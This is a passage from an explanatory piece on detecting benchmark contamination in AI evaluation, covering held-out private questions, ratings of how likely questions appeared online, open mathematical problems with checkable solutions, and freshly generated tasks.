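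Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. Models rank almost exactly the same on the public questions as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.97. If a future model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developers would probably have trained it on the public ones. This check is weakest for Google's models, because the company's researchers have all the questions.

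Zhou and colleagues deal with the problem by rating how likely each question is to have appeared in textbooks or online. The ratings can help explain why a model succeeds on familiar questions, but they go out of date once a benchmark becomes popular and people copy its questions.

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes a different approach, giving models open mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. Developers can't train on an answer that nobody knows. But a correct solution mainly shows what a model can achieve, and the sceptic already accepts that evidence. An open problem also works only once, because the published solution can become training data for the next model. Shell games and scrambled alphabets don't have this problem, because a tester can generate new ones each time.
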